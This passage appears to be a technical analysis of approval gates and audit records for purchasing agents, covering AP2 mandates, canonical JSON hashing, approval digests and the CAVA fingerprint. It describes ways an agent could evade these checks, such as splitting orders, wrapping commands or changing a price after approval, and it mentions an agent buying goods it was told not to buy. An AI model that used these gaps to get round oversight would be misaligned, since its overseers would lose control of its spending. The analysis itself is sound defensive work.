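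AP2's documentation defines the cap as a whole number of cents, but its example sets a maximum of 100.50. It gives no unit for the total budget, which its example shows as 1000.00. If one program writes a budget in cents and another reads it as euros, the limit becomes a hundred times larger.

### How a 5% tolerance adds up

Suppose the company orders 20 monitors every month for a year and allows each order to cost up to 5% more than the planned 4,800 euros. It plans to spend 12 × 4,800 = 57,600 euros. If every order costs the full 5% extra, the company spends 12 × 5,040 = 60,480 euros, 2,880 more than planned, and no order fails a check.

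The result is much worse if the software measures each 5% from the previous order instead of the original price. Order *n* can then cost 4,800 × 1.05ⁿ euros:

| Order | Highest price, measured from 4,800 | Overspend so far | Highest price, measured from the previous order | Overspend so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,040 | 240 | 5,040 | 240 |
| 2 | 5,040 | 480 | 5,292 | 732 |
| 6 | 5,040 | 1,440 | 6,432 | 5,482 |
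| 12 | 5,040 | 2,880 | 8,620 | 22,622 |

By December, the company is paying 80% more than the original price and has spent 39% more than planned for the year. A tolerance should therefore always be measured from the price a person approved.

Even a fixed base doesn't limit the number of orders. Thirty orders at 5,040 euros would each be within tolerance but total 151,200 euros. AP2 has two limits for this: one on how often the agent may pay and, optionally, how many times, and one on the total budget. With a budget of 57,600 euros, eleven orders at 5,040 use 55,440 and leave 2,160, so the twelfth fails even at the original price. The manager then has to decide whether to pay more.

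The limit on the number of payments is ambiguous, and developers should settle its meaning before they rely on it. A payment is within the limit if the maximum is at least "the current occurrences", which could include or exclude the payment being checked. A program that counts only earlier payments would allow thirteen payments under a maximum of twelve.

### Rules for the vendor

A gate should match merchants on a stable identifier rather than a display name, because merchants choose their own names, two merchants can share a name, and an honest merchant may change its name. AP2 describes a merchant by an identifier, a name and, optionally, a website. The payee in a payment must appear in the list that the user signed.

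The documentation is also inconsistent about the merchant identifier. The schema requires one, but the short examples of allowed merchants give only a name and a website. A developer who copied them would have no identifier to match. The schema doesn't specify who assigns the identifier. A company can use its own vendor numbers, as long as every party checking the mandate uses the same ones, or it can use a named public register.

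The merchant record has no field for a bank account. This matters little for a card payment, since the buyer never sends money directly to V-118's account, but in a bank transfer the account determines who is paid. The safest rule is to treat new bank details as a new vendor. The company could derive the payee identifier from the vendor number and the IBAN, for example by hashing both. If someone then changed the account on file, the identifier would change, and no existing mandate would cover the new one.

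The manager would then get a new request, and somebody could confirm the change with V-118 by calling a phone number already on record. This delays payments when a vendor really does change banks, but that happens rarely enough to justify the delay. The identifier has to come from the account that will receive the money. If the payment system looks up the account again after the check, it could get a different account from the one that was checked.

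### A test of the reference implementation

In October 2026, Kodathala and colleagues tested the price and merchant limits in AP2's reference implementation, the sample code that accompanies the specification. They ran version 0.2.0 locally with placeholder data and read the source code of its sample approval screen. They judged the signed mandates favourably, although they were comparing AP2 with their own gateway.

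The checks on limits withstood every attack tested. AP2 has a single whole-number amount field, so an attacker cannot cancel a large amount with a negative one, as is possible in systems that add up several amount fields. A misleading display name did not redirect a payment, because the code matches payees by their identifiers. The agent also could not replace a payee or currency that the user had fixed in an open mandate.

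They found two weaknesses, both of which depend on the *integrator*, the company that builds the code into a product:

- **The display.** The sample screen shows the payee's name, while the check uses the identifier. The code neither limits the length of the name nor handles invisible characters in it. Two different payees can therefore look the same to the person approving.
- **The budget.** The code adds up earlier payments only if the integrator stores them and supplies the total. Without that, each payment starts from zero. Under a budget of 6,000 euros, two orders of 4,800 would both pass.

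Kodathala and colleagues describe these as problems with the sample or the integration, not as breaks of the signed mandate. That seems right, but an integrator who copies the sample also copies its display. The budget is hard to get right because the credential provider, the network and the processor may each see only some of the payments. One of them needs the complete total, and it has to approve each payment and add it to that total in a single indivisible step.

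The test covered only part of the protocol. The study marked seven of its twelve attacks as not applicable to AP2, including a change of arguments between approval and execution. The results therefore support the checks on limits, but they don't show whether real merchants compare the order's hash before they charge.

### From the user's instruction to the outcome

Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, raises another criticism, about what the records prove after something has gone wrong. In the example, a user tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. The agent's provider has a record of the instruction, the retailer has the order and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them links the charge to the task.

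Luitel criticizes present-day records in general, and he credits AP2 with meeting some of his requirements. The protocol supplies much of the link those records lack. In a dispute, an investigator can recompute the order's hash, check that both mandates refer to it, and match each receipt to its mandate. For the monitors, this would connect the manager's limits to V-118's order and to the charge.

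AP2 could also have stopped the shirt purchase, because a user who asked only for a search would not have signed a mandate to buy. But it can stop a purchase only where the merchant or the payment company demands a mandate. A retailer that accepted an ordinary login and a stored card would still have sold the shirt.

The protocol leaves gaps at the start and end of a purchase. The shopping agent first turns the user's words into limits, and the specification does not prescribe a method for this. The protocol's mandates have fields for the limits but none for the original request. If the agent turns "about 20 monitors, if they're cheap" into a mandate for exactly 20 at up to 260 euros, only the manager can catch the mistake, by reading the screen. Luitel proposes that the agent's provider keep the original request next to the structured version so that investigators can compare them. After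 the purchase, the receipts record whether the merchant accepted the order and whether the payment succeeded, but not whether 20 working monitors arrived.

Luitel also objects that AP2 does not specify who bears a loss, how long companies must keep their records or how anyone retrieves them. AP2 does leave retention and retrieval out of scope. Version 0.2 describes an automated way to fetch the Checkout Mandate by the order's hash as valuable, but doesn't define one. American law may not resolve these issues soon. A Senate bill from July 2026, the AI AGENT Act, would require certain agents to keep real-time records, but according to Luitel it would not expressly require a chain of evidence across companies.

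### High-value and unfamiliar purchases

A mandate enforces limits that somebody has already chosen. The company still has to decide which purchases an agent may complete alone. The Legal Context Protocol (LCP), an open standard for publishing and recording the legal terms of agents' purchases, offers a simple rule for that decision. The American Arbitration Association and the technology company Integra Ledger maintain the standard.

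The rule is in Legal Context Protocol's *Buyer Policy*, part of a draft that predates the launch in June 2026. Before an agent signs anything, the buyer's own software compares the deal with the buyer's policy. The draft suggests several reasons to stop and ask:

- The commitment exceeds a set amount of money.
- The buyer has never dealt with this counterparty before.
- The terms name a jurisdiction or a dispute-resolution body that is new to the buyer.
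- The agent has marked the transaction as anomalous for some other reason.

The agent's signing process then halts until a person, or a supervisor agent with greater authority, approves. PYMNTS reported that the protocol halts high-value or unfamiliar purchases until a person signs off. This overstates the rule, because the section is advisory, another agent can give the approval, and each company sets its own threshold. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* states that the protocol is not a checkpoint and does not block a deal. The two accounts are compatible because the halt happens in the buyer's software rather than in the payment path, so a company that hasn't installed such software gets no halt.

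With a threshold of 5,000 euros, an order from V-118 at 240 euros a monitor would go through, and one at 255 would wait for the manager. The first order from V-118 would wait at any price. If the company derives its payee identifiers from bank accounts, an order with changed bank details would also wait, because the payee would count as a first-time counterparty.

Each condition is easy to satisfy in a way that defeats its purpose. An agent could split a 5,100-euro order into two of 2,550, and neither would reach the threshold. A fraudulent vendor could become familiar by selling the company one cheap cable. The threshold should therefore apply to the total spent with each vendor over some period, and a vendor's first large order should require a decision even if it follows a small one.

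In LCP, the seller publishes its terms with their SHA-256 hash, and the buyer's agent downloads the document, checks it against the hash and records the hash with the payment. This record later proves which terms the seller offered, but not that the manager approved them. If V-118 replaced a 30-day return policy with a no-returns policy and published the new terms with their new hash, the agent's check would still succeed. To detect the change, the company has to store the hash of the terms when the manager approves the order and compare it with the hash of the current terms before the agent pays.

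## Approval digests in Microsoft's toolkit and two internet drafts

Comparing a stored hash with a fresh one is easy for a seller's terms, because the terms are one file with fixed bytes. It is harder for a tool call, whose bytes can change as it passes between programs. The agent's software may write the call in Python, the gate may rewrite it in Rust, and the vendor's service may read it in JavaScript. JSON libraries in these languages can write the same data differently. AegisAgent's *ADR-0003* (2026), a design record from an open-source approval project, makes the hash's protection of an approval depend on the project's four implementations, in Python, Go, TypeScript and Rust, all computing the same hash for the same action.

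### How RFC 8785 produces identical bytes

The usual remedy is RFC 8785, the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS). It dates from 2020 and is an informational document, not an internet standard, but most of the designs below build on it. A program that follows JCS parses the JSON and writes the data out again by fixed rules:

- It sorts the field names in every object, including nested ones.
- It removes all whitespace between fields and values but leaves spaces inside strings alone.
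- It writes characters directly and escapes only quotation marks, backslashes and control characters, each in one prescribed way.
- It reads every number as a 64-bit floating-point value and writes it as JavaScript would, with no trailing zeros.

Here are two spellings of part of the monitor order:

```json
{"tool": "create_order",
 "arguments": {"vendor_id": "V-118", "quantity": 20, "unit_price": 240.00}}
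```

```json
{"arguments": {"unit_price": 2.4e2, "quantity": 20, "vendor_id": "\u0056-118"},
 "tool": "create_order"}
```

The second puts the fields in another order, uses scientific notation for the price and replaces the letter V with its escape code. JCS turns both into the same line, so they have the same hash:

```json
{"arguments":{"quantity":20,"unit_price":240,"vendor_id":"V-118"},"tool":"create_order"}
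```

JCS does not allow duplicate field names in an object. The gate has to enforce this itself, because many JSON parsers keep one of the two values without warning. If an order contained two unit prices, the gate might hash one and the vendor's software might read the other. The gate can avoid this by rejecting duplicates and sending the canonical bytes instead of the text it received.

### Differences that a typed schema has to settle

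JCS standardises how a program writes JSON, not what the JSON means. (Wang's CAVA design attempts the harder task of recognising calls with equivalent meanings.) It therefore gives different bytes for each of these pairs:

| Pair | Why the hashes differ | What the schema should do |
|---|---|---|
| `240` and `"240"` | One is a number, the other a string | Reject the string |
| No `attachments` field and `"attachments": null` | Only one has the field | Fill in a defined default, otherwise reject `null` |
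| "é" as one character and as "e" plus an accent | The character codes differ | Reject both in identifiers, normalise in free text |
| The same two attachments in opposite order | JCS keeps the order of arrays | Sort if order has no meaning, otherwise leave alone |
| `09:00:00Z` and `10:00:00+01:00` on the same day | The strings differ, though the instant is the same | Convert to one UTC format, or reject other formats |

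A *typed schema* lists the arguments a tool accepts, with a type and format for each. In Kodathala and colleagues' gateway, the schema is also *closed*, so the gateway refuses any call with an unlisted argument. Hashing an unlisted argument would protect it from later changes, but the gateway would have no rule for interpreting it or showing it to the manager.

Normalising is safe if both spellings mean the same thing to the tool. The gate should also normalise before the manager decides and then send the normalised version. If it hashes the normalised version but forwards the original, nobody checks the differences that normalisation removed.

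Rejecting a price sent as a string does little harm, because the agent can resubmit it as a number. Converting strings would require further decisions, such as whether "240,00" means 240 or 24,000.

Missing fields need more care. In a new order, a missing attachment list, a null and an empty list probably all mean there are no attachments, so the schema can write an empty list for all three. But in a change to an existing order, a missing delivery date often means "leave the date alone", and a null means "remove it". If the schema treated the two as the same, approving one would also approve the other.

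Unicode, the system that assigns a code to each character, has a standard normalisation, NFC, that merges the two spellings of "é". It does not merge the Latin "a" with the Cyrillic "а", a different letter that looks the same. Vendor numbers, currency codes and IBANs need only ASCII (unaccented Latin letters, digits and common punctuation), so the schema can reject everything else in those fields. NFC is reasonable for a delivery note but risky for a file name, because some file systems can store the two spellings as separate files.

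The order of an array matters for the arguments of a shell command but usually not for a list of email recipients. *Action Reference*, an internet draft (Etcheverry and Ives, 2026), requires programs to sort a set of values and join them with commas. Joining can create ambiguity, since the values "a,b" and "c" give the same text as "a" and "b,c". A program that joins values this way should reject any value that contains a comma. A sorted JSON array doesn't have this problem.

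The same draft requires every timestamp to be in UTC, end in Z and have exactly three digits after the decimal point, so each instant can be written in only one way. A delivery date needs a different rule because it names a calendar day, not an instant. Midnight on 18 December in Berlin is 23:00 on 17 December in UTC, so a program that converted the monitors' delivery date to a UTC timestamp could move it by a day.

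Kodathala and colleagues apply similar rules to other types of argument. Their gateway makes file paths absolute, lowercases email addresses, keeps shell commands as lists of arguments, and reduces web addresses to scheme, host, port and path. Some of these rules merge inputs that another system may distinguish. For example, a mail server is allowed to treat Anna@ and anna@ as different mailboxes, though few do. The gateway executes its stored, normalised copy, so it uses the same address it hashed.

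A schema can't make the hashes match when two designs name their fields differently. *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026), another internet draft, defines a value called `action_ref`, computed from an agent, an action type, a scope and a timestamp. Etcheverry and Ives define a value with the same name, computed from the same kinds of information. But one draft calls the first field `agentId` and the other calls it `agent_id`, so the hashes differ even when both programs apply JCS correctly.

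Normalisation rules also change. *JCS Canonicalisation Discipline for Agentic-Payment Receipts* (2026), a draft on payment records, requires programs to apply its normalisation rules before JCS and to store the version of the rules in each receipt. An approval gate likewise needs to record the version, so that if someone updates the schema while an order is waiting for the manager, the gate can still check the order by the rules it used to compute h(A).

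That draft also describes a comparison of JCS libraries in eight programming languages, and a later revision of *JCS Canonicalisation Discipline* reports 192 cases in which their output agreed byte for byte. This suggests that developers can get consistent results by using an existing library. Microsoft's approval code departs from JCS in one respect, which caused mismatches.

### Microsoft's ADR 0030

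Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is software for controlling what agents may do. Its developers document design choices in architecture decision records (ADRs). ADR 0030 specifies an approval protocol that ties each approval to one action. Kodathala and colleagues ran their attacks against the protocol's code and judged the protocol the strongest outside design they tested.

The digest covers the "whole action binding". When the action changed after approval, the check failed with the error `action_digest_mismatch`. An extra recipient or account under an inconspicuous field name also changed the digest. On the monitor order, a price of 255 euros or an attached customer list would therefore stop execution. A new bank account for V-118 would stop it only if the program includes the account number in the action it submits.

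The toolkit allows each approval to be used only once. If a stage requires a person, a language model's recommendation does not satisfy it. The protocol fails closed, and under a separate record, ADR-0013, the toolkit also fails closed when a policy evaluation hits an error.

Six of the twelve attacks applied to this design. Four failed, and two had partial results. In one of those two, the code opened 50 pending approvals, because ADR 0030 leaves rate limits to the program that uses the code. A digest does not help a manager handle that many requests.

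The other concerns numbers. The toolkit writes floating-point numbers as Python does, which its documentation acknowledges, and not as RFC 8785 requires. Kodathala and colleagues took five sample numbers and found that three would hash differently in a verifier written in another language. The following values, chosen here for illustration, show how the two formats diverge:

| Floating-point value | As Python writes it | As RFC 8785 writes it |
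|---|---|---|
| 239.99 | `239.99` | `239.99` |
| 240 | `240.0` | `240` |
| 0.00001 | `1e-05` | `0.00001` |
| 10 quadrillion | `1e+16` | `10000000000000000` |

Suppose the toolkit computes h(A) in Python for a monitor at 240 euros, and V-118's service checks the order in JavaScript. The service hashes `240`, gets a different value and refuses an unaltered order. The same order would pass at 239.99 euros. How often orders would fail depends on their prices, so the result of three in five does not estimate it. If a company stored its prices as floating-point numbers and charged whole euros, every order would fail.

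This fault cannot let a wrong order through, because Python writes enough digits to distinguish any two floating-point values, so two different prices never produce the same bytes. The mismatch occurs when one price produces two sets of bytes. Rounding each number before hashing it to prevent this would introduce a more serious fault, because different prices could then produce the same bytes. If the gate rounded to whole euros and forwarded the original number, an approval at 240 euros would also cover 240.40.

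RFC 8785 (JCS) treats numbers as 64-bit floating-point values, which can't represent every whole number above 9,007,199,254,740,992. It therefore writes that number and the next one up identically. If a tool reads account or order numbers from the original text as exact integers, actions on two different accounts or orders could share a hash. The schema should treat long identifiers as strings and reject numbers outside the range that floating point represents exactly.

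### Money in whole cents

The simplest way to avoid the mismatches between languages is to store money as an integer in the currency's smallest unit. The monitor then costs 24000 cents, and the order comes to 480000. Python and JavaScript write these integers identically, and sums are exact. In floating point, 0.1 plus 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004, so two programs that calculate a total in different ways can get different hashes for the same order.

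The field's name should include the unit, as in `unit_price_minor`. AP2's documentation shows why, because it defines a cap in whole cents and then sets it to 100.50. The schema should also reject `24000.0`, which a Python program produces when it stores the amount as a floating-point number.

The program should convert the price to cents directly from its decimal text, without using floating point. Multiplying 4.35 by 100 in floating point gives 434.99999999999994, so a program that cuts off the decimals charges 434 cents instead of 435.

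The hash also has to include the currency. The number 24000 could mean 240 euros, 24,000 yen or 24 Kuwaiti dinars, because the yen has no smaller unit in use and the dinar has 1,000 fils. Prices below one cent, such as a quarter of a cent per database query, need a smaller unit, which the schema should fix in advance.

### What each draft does with a changed price

Etcheverry and Ives's Action Reference and Toraman's NOA Action Digest both use JCS and SHA-256. Both build their main identifier from strings alone, which avoids the number problem in that step. They differ in which facts about an action they include.

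Neither draft is a standard. Internet drafts are valid for at most six months, and readers should cite them only as work in progress. Version 03 of Action Reference, from August 2026, expires on 16 February 2027 and is intended as an informational document. The header of version 01 of the NOA draft, dated 14 August 2026, lists the standards track as its intended status, but any author can request that.

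Action Reference hashes exactly four fields:

action_ref = SHA-256(JCS({agent_id, action_type, scope, timestamp}))

For the monitor order, the input might be:

```json
{"action_type":"order.create","agent_id":"purchasing.example.com","scope":"V-118","timestamp":"2026-12-01T09:00:00.000Z"}
```

The price is not among the hashed fields, so `action_ref` is the same at 240 and at 255 euros. It would also be the same if the order were for 200 monitors, or for keyboards. Etcheverry and Ives chose so few fields because they want an identifier that an auditor, a payment service and a policy gate can each compute without trusting one another's records. Each of them needs every hashed field to compute it, so each extra field is one more fact to disclose.

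The draft checks the arguments separately. It describes three records, one from before execution, one of the decision and one from afterwards, and a verifier makes four comparisons across them:

- `action_ref` shows whether the records concern the same call.
- `original_args_digest` covers the arguments that the agent proposed.
- `effective_args_digest` covers the arguments that the system sent.
- `authorization_ref` shows whether the records refer to the same decision.

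If the price rises after the system writes the pre-execution record, the `effective_args_digest` comparison fails. Separate digests for proposed and sent arguments are useful when a gate is allowed to change a call, for example by removing an attachment.

`authorization_ref` does not cover the price either, because it is a hash of only `action_ref`, the authorised scope, the time of the decision and a policy identifier. The manager's decision would have the same `authorization_ref` whether she had approved 240 or 255 euros. Linking her decision to the price then depends on the records that hold the argument digests and on whoever signs them. A gate that uses this draft should put the argument digest in the signed decision record, next to `authorization_ref`.

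A developer could instead write the price into `scope`, which may contain any non-empty text except a hash of the original intent. That would detect the change, but every party would have to build the text the same way, and everyone who checks the identifier could see the price.

The timestamp also causes problems. If the agent resubmits an unchanged order with a new timestamp, `action_ref` changes, so the gate has to keep the original timestamp. Two orders from the same agent to the same vendor in the same millisecond share an identifier, even if one is for monitors and the other for chairs.

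Two of the draft's remarks on JCS could also mislead developers. The draft says that a simple call to Python's `json.dumps` gives compatible bytes for plain ASCII input, but by default that function keeps fields in their existing order and adds spaces after commas and colons, so developers have to change both settings. The draft also says that JCS sorts field names by Unicode code point, whereas RFC 8785 sorts them by UTF-16 code unit. The two orders agree for the draft's four ASCII names but can differ if a tool's field names contain emoji or certain rare characters.

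The NOA Action Digest has ten fields. They include the hash of the signed approval record, the action's identifier and name, the identifier and hash of a single-use execution grant, and the grant's nonce. One field, `actionParamsHash`, is a hash of the action's parameters. Toraman computes the digest in two stages:

digest = SHA-256("NOA-ActionDigest-v0.1-dig:" + SHA-256(JCS(ten fields)))

The fixed text at the start prevents other software from treating the digest as a hash that the system made for another purpose. Without the labels on the ten fields, swapping the action's identifier and its name could give the same input, and one of the draft's test cases checks that a program rejects such a swap.

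If the unit price is one of the parameters, a rise to 255 euros changes `actionParamsHash` and therefore the digest. To detect the change, somebody has to compute the hash from the order the agent actually sends. The draft's verification procedure takes all ten values from the signed approval documents, computes the digest from them, and compares it with the digest an outside system recorded, for instance in the reference field of V-118's order.

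Suppose the agent sends an order at 255 euros but copies the digest from the approval at 240 euros into that field. The verifier recomputes the digest from the approval and gets a match, so the check doesn't detect the new price. The draft deliberately defines no link to what was executed, so a gate that uses it has to hash the parameters of the final payload and compare the result with `actionParamsHash` before sending it.

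Assuming that the gate does this, the two identifiers respond to changes as follows:

| Change to the monitor order | Action Reference's `action_ref` | NOA Action Digest |
|---|---|---|
| Price rises to 255 euros | Same | Different |
| V-118's bank account changes | Same | Same, unless the account is a parameter |
| Customer list attached | Same | Different, if attachments are parameters |
| Agent retries the unchanged order | Same, if it keeps the timestamp | Different, because the nonce is new |

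`action_ref` is too coarse for deciding whether to execute, because an agent could change nearly everything about the order without changing `action_ref`. The full NOA digest covers enough, but it identifies the particular attempt, so it changes on a retry even when there is no reason to call the manager again. `actionParamsHash` alone is the better test of whether the order has changed.

### What the execution-grant profile binds

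An order can stay the same while the reasons for approving it change. Wu, Zhang, Wang and Deng (2026) address this in *From Intent to Execution Grant* by binding the decision's circumstances along with the action. Their September 2026 profile, EBL-Core, sets the conditions a system must meet before an agent's action receives permission to execute.

The action has six fields: the actor, the operation, the target, the parameters, the declared effects and the scope of the authority it needs. Every parameter that affects execution must have a single fixed value at the time of the decision. If the payment system chose V-118's bank account after the approval, the approved action would have been incomplete, and the profile would require a new decision. This rule is stricter than hashing the vendor number and looking up the account later.

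The profile records the decision in an *execution release contract*. Besides the hash of the action, the contract binds:

- the structured statement of what the user intended;
- the versions of two policies, a root policy and an operational policy that may add restrictions but not remove any;
- the evidence that each policy requires, and the evidence supplied;
- the context of the decision, such as relevant account data;
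- the time of the decision and the period in which it is valid;
- the decision, the reason and the steps that led to it;
- the issuer and a nonce.

The contract permits nothing by itself, but a system may use it to issue an *execution grant* for one execution of that exact action. Before using the grant, the system checks that the action, both policy versions, the evidence and the context still have the same identities, and that the grant has not expired. Editing the operational policy after the manager's approval therefore invalidates the grant, even if the edit only makes the policy stricter.

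The profile does not support bounded approvals, which Wu and colleagues leave to a future extension, so the monitor order would stop at either 255 or 239 euros.

The number of harmless orders the profile stops depends largely on what the company puts into the context, as with the state hash in Fatmi's system. If the context includes the number of monitors in stock, a sale to another customer would invalidate the grant. The profile treats the current time as a separate input because including it in the context would invalidate every grant immediately.

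The final check, the use of the grant and the effect must also happen as one indivisible step. A company can do this when all three are changes to its own database. It is much harder for a purchase when the vendor, V-118, runs the ordering system, because the company can't normally lock its own records and the vendor's in a single transaction.

Wu and colleagues tested a small reference implementation for financial transfers. It gave the specified result in 34 fixed cases and in 15 checks of changed actions and grant states. In each of 100 trials, 32 simultaneous attempts to use one grant produced exactly one test transfer. The designers ran these tests themselves, with grants held in the memory of a single program. They present the results as evidence that the rules can run, not that the software is ready for production.

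The declared effects are the least dependable part of the binding. The hash covers the effects the agent declared for the order, and the profile relies on the service carrying out the order to produce those effects.

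## CAVA, a fingerprint of what an action means

JCS produces the same bytes for different ways of writing the same JSON object, but it can't match a JSON object with a shell command or a click on a web page. An agent can often perform the same action in any of these forms. To publish code, it might run `git push origin main` in a shell, call a function in a software development kit (SDK), click a release button in a browser, or send a request to an API. Each form leaves a different record with a different hash.

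In June 2026, Wang proposed Canonical Action Verification and Attestation (CAVA), which computes the fingerprint from a description of what the action does. Simpler methods misjudge some commands. If a policy requires approval for one exact text, an agent can avoid it by writing the command differently. A policy that checks only the first word misses commands that run inside another program, called a *wrapper*. In `bash -c "git push origin main"`, for example, the first word is `bash`. Searching the whole text for dangerous phrases also flags harmless commands, such as `echo "kubectl delete namespace prod"`, which only prints text.

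### The canonical action object

CAVA turns a raw event *a* into an object with nine parts:

C(a) = (v, r, e, o, k, S, τ, u, m)

The values in the last column are one plausible way to describe the monitor order.

| Symbol | Meaning | Monitor order |
|---|---|---|
| v | Version of the schema | `osuite.cavav1` |
| r | Runtime family, the kind of software through which the agent acts | `mcp` |
| e | Program or tool | `create_order` |
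| o | Operation, under a standard name | `order` |
| k | Risk category | `payment` |
| S | Systems touched | V-118's ordering system |
| τ | Whether anyone can reverse the action | `false` |
| u | Target or subject | `V-118` |
| m | A limited amount of metadata from the adapter | `hosted-agent` |

MCP (Model Context Protocol) is a common way for agents to call tools. An *adapter* is the code that captures events from one runtime. The fingerprint, F(a) = H(canon(C(a))), covers "selected canonical fields" of this object. Wang does not list these fields, so it is somewhat unclear what enters the hash.

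The protocol runs from the raw event to a record that an outsider can check:

1. **Capture.** The adapter records the event and its context.
2. **Normalise.** A parser removes wrappers, resolves alternative names and fills in C(a).
3. **Interpret.** Detectors look for patterns that matter to a policy.
4. **Fingerprint.** The system computes F(a).
5. **Bind.** It attaches the policy's outcome and any approval or denial to F(a).
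6. **Close.** It adds the result, the evidence, any exceptions and a summary of side effects.
7. **Attest.** Optionally, somebody signs the record or publishes its digest on a ledger.

The third step exists because company rules rarely name commands. A rule is more likely to forbid public links to confidential files than to forbid one file-sharing site. Wang therefore defines a *pattern layer*:

P(C(a), B(a), D(a)) → {p₁, …, pₙ}

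B(a) describes the boundary the action crosses, including whether the destination is public and whose account the agent uses. D(a) describes the data, including its sensitivity. The output is a set of patterns, each with a severity, a confidence level, supporting evidence and a minimum decision. The seven reference patterns include weakening a security control, exposing a credential and tampering with the agent's own rules. A company can allow a pattern in a test environment and require approval for it in production.

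An attached customer list could match the pattern for *hidden externality*, in which an ordinary-looking task causes an upload or a handoff to a vendor. The policy could then stop the order even if the order's fingerprint had not changed. The fingerprint might well stay the same, because under the formal definition the hash covers C(a) but not B(a) or D(a).

### False matches and false mismatches

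A fingerprint can be wrong in two ways. In a *false match*, two actions that need separate decisions have the same fingerprint, so an approval for one also covers the other. In a *false mismatch*, two versions of the same action have different fingerprints, so the gate stops a harmless rewrite.

Adding fields to the hash can remove false matches and create false mismatches, but not the reverse. If F₂ hashes every field that F₁ hashes plus some others, then F₂(a) = F₂(b) implies F₁(a) = F₁(b), barring hash collisions. A better parser can reduce both errors, for example by treating `bash -c` as only a wrapper and distinguishing settings of the same command that do different things.

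A false match is the more serious error because the unapproved action runs without any visible sign, whereas a false mismatch produces a second request, which the manager can see and answer. That favours fine fingerprints for high-stakes actions, although a manager who gets ten needless requests a day will probably stop reading them. Wang classes a false match as a critical defect and calls it a "fingerprint collision". The two actions became identical before they were hashed, so the hash function has not failed.

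Fingerprinting an action's raw text can also give false matches. During the rollout of OSuite, the commercial product that includes CAVA, similar terminal commands looked identical even though one stayed local and another reached a production or public system. Text can't distinguish such commands when it relies on names. In `git push origin main`, "origin" is a name for a server, much as "V-118" is a name for a vendor, and it can refer to different servers on different machines.

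Wang corrected the fingerprint to include the operation, target, effect, externality and policy-relevant context. But effect and externality are not among the nine parts of C(a), so the paper contains two accounts of what the hash covers. Anyone adopting CAVA should get the exact list from the code.

Normalising a command requires detailed knowledge of the program. Wang treats `git -c push.default=simple push origin main` as the same action as `git push origin main`, which is reasonable for that setting. But other settings passed with `-c` can change where the code goes, so a parser that dropped them all would wrongly match commands that do different things.

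Fatmi's Faramesh system has the same difficulty with ordinary words. It gives the same hash to the sentence "Deploy the payments service to production" and to tool calls named `deploy` and `release`. Some companies use "deploy" for putting code on their servers and "release" for making it available to customers, so this would be a false match for them. The preprint requires proposals with equivalent effects to have the same canonical form. No general procedure can decide whether two programs have the same effects, so somebody has to write the equivalences for each tool.

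Fatmi also reports a test in which 10,000 canonicalisations all produced the same hash. This shows consistency, but a faulty canonicaliser that assigned the same hash to every action would also pass.

### Two prices and two runtimes

None of the nine parts of C(a) is defined as an amount. For payments, Wang lists "amount or obligation class when available" among the evidence a reviewer should get, but does not say that it enters the hash. Even if it does, a class might be a band broad enough to contain both 4,800 and 5,100 euros. An adapter could put the price in its metadata, but no rule requires this or specifies that the metadata is hashed.

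Going by the published fields, the monitor order has the same fingerprint at 240 euros as at 255, and would have the same one if it were for 200 monitors. The list of changes that make a CAVA approval lapse doesn't include a change in amount either.

Suppose the agent places the order once through an MCP tool and once by clicking through V-118's website. The runtime changes from `mcp` to `browser`, and the tool and adapter probably change too. If the hash includes any field that changed, the fingerprints differ. The benchmark's definitions suggest that Wang does not expect them to match, because they test whether rewritten commands reach the same fingerprint but only whether different runtimes preserve "comparable action semantics".

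That weaker standard matters little for approvals, because CAVA ties each approval to a session and switching to the browser would normally require a new one anyway. It is more useful for policy and auditing, where a company can write one rule for orders and find every order in its records.

The browser version is also harder to describe correctly. The raw event may record only that the agent clicked something, so the adapter has to work out from the page what the click does. If it can't, Wang wants the system to lower its confidence and route the action accordingly. The same applies to an unfamiliar script, because a name like `release-prod.sh` reveals little about what the script does.

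Fatmi's canonical form makes a different choice. It includes the action's parameters and has no field for the runtime:

| Pair of orders | Raw text | CAVA's published fields | Fatmi's canonical form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same tool call, JSON fields in another order | Different | Same | Same |
| 240 euros and 255 euros | Different | Same, unless hashed metadata includes the price | Different |
| Tool call and browser | Different | Different, if the runtime or tool is hashed | Same, if the browser adapter recovers every field |

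For a purchase, a company could use both kinds of fingerprint. The CAVA fingerprint would identify the action as an order and select the policy, and an exact hash of the arguments would show whether the order had changed since the manager approved it.

### The benchmark

Wang tested CAVA on 96 seed scenarios, expanded into 384 variants across four runtime families: shell hooks, MCP-style tools, browser automation and records from managed agents. Of the two baselines, one tied decisions to the raw text and the other classified a command by its first two words.

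| Property | Raw text | First token | CAVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten actions keep their fingerprint | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Different actions stay separate | 1.000 | 0.750 | 1.000 |
| Wrapped high-impact actions are recognised | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Harmless text avoids a false alarm | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| Approval is valid only for the original fingerprint | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
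| Receipt hash can be reproduced | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Altered receipt is rejected | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Different runtimes give comparable actions | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Semantic patterns are detected | 0.000 | 0.333 | 1.000 |

The first two rows show the trade-off. Raw text kept every pair of different actions apart but matched none of the rewrites. CAVA kept the different actions apart and matched the rewrites, which suggests that its parser handles these wrappers and aliases well.

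The perfect scores come from few cases. The suites behind them list 79 checks in total, some of which are ablation cases. The suite that tests whether CAVA keeps different actions separate has only eight pairs, which Wang describes as actions that share words, tools or context. The separate casebook of 24 attacks includes one that reuses an approval for a different code branch, but none that changes only the price. CAVA could therefore score 1.000 and still miss the rise to 255 euros.

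Some of the baselines also scored zero for reasons that have little to do with fingerprints. They had no receipts, so they could not reproduce one or detect a change to it, but a system could easily pass both tests by hashing the raw command and signing the result. The approval score has a similar problem, because its definition requires a canonical fingerprint, which raw text lacks. A gate that hashed the exact text would still reject an approval for a different branch if the command named the branch.

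In the ablations, Wang considers what happens without each component:

| Removed component | Retained score |
|---|---|
| Wrapper parsing | 0.00 |
| Aliases for particular tools and services | 0.50 |
| Canonical fingerprint | 0.00 |
| Receipt verifier | 0.00 |
| Link to the process that decides who may approve | 0.25 |

These are "expected" scores for the affected suites, and their round values look more like design estimates than measurements. They are plausible inferences about the parts. For instance, a system that doesn't look inside `bash -c` can't recognise a command there.

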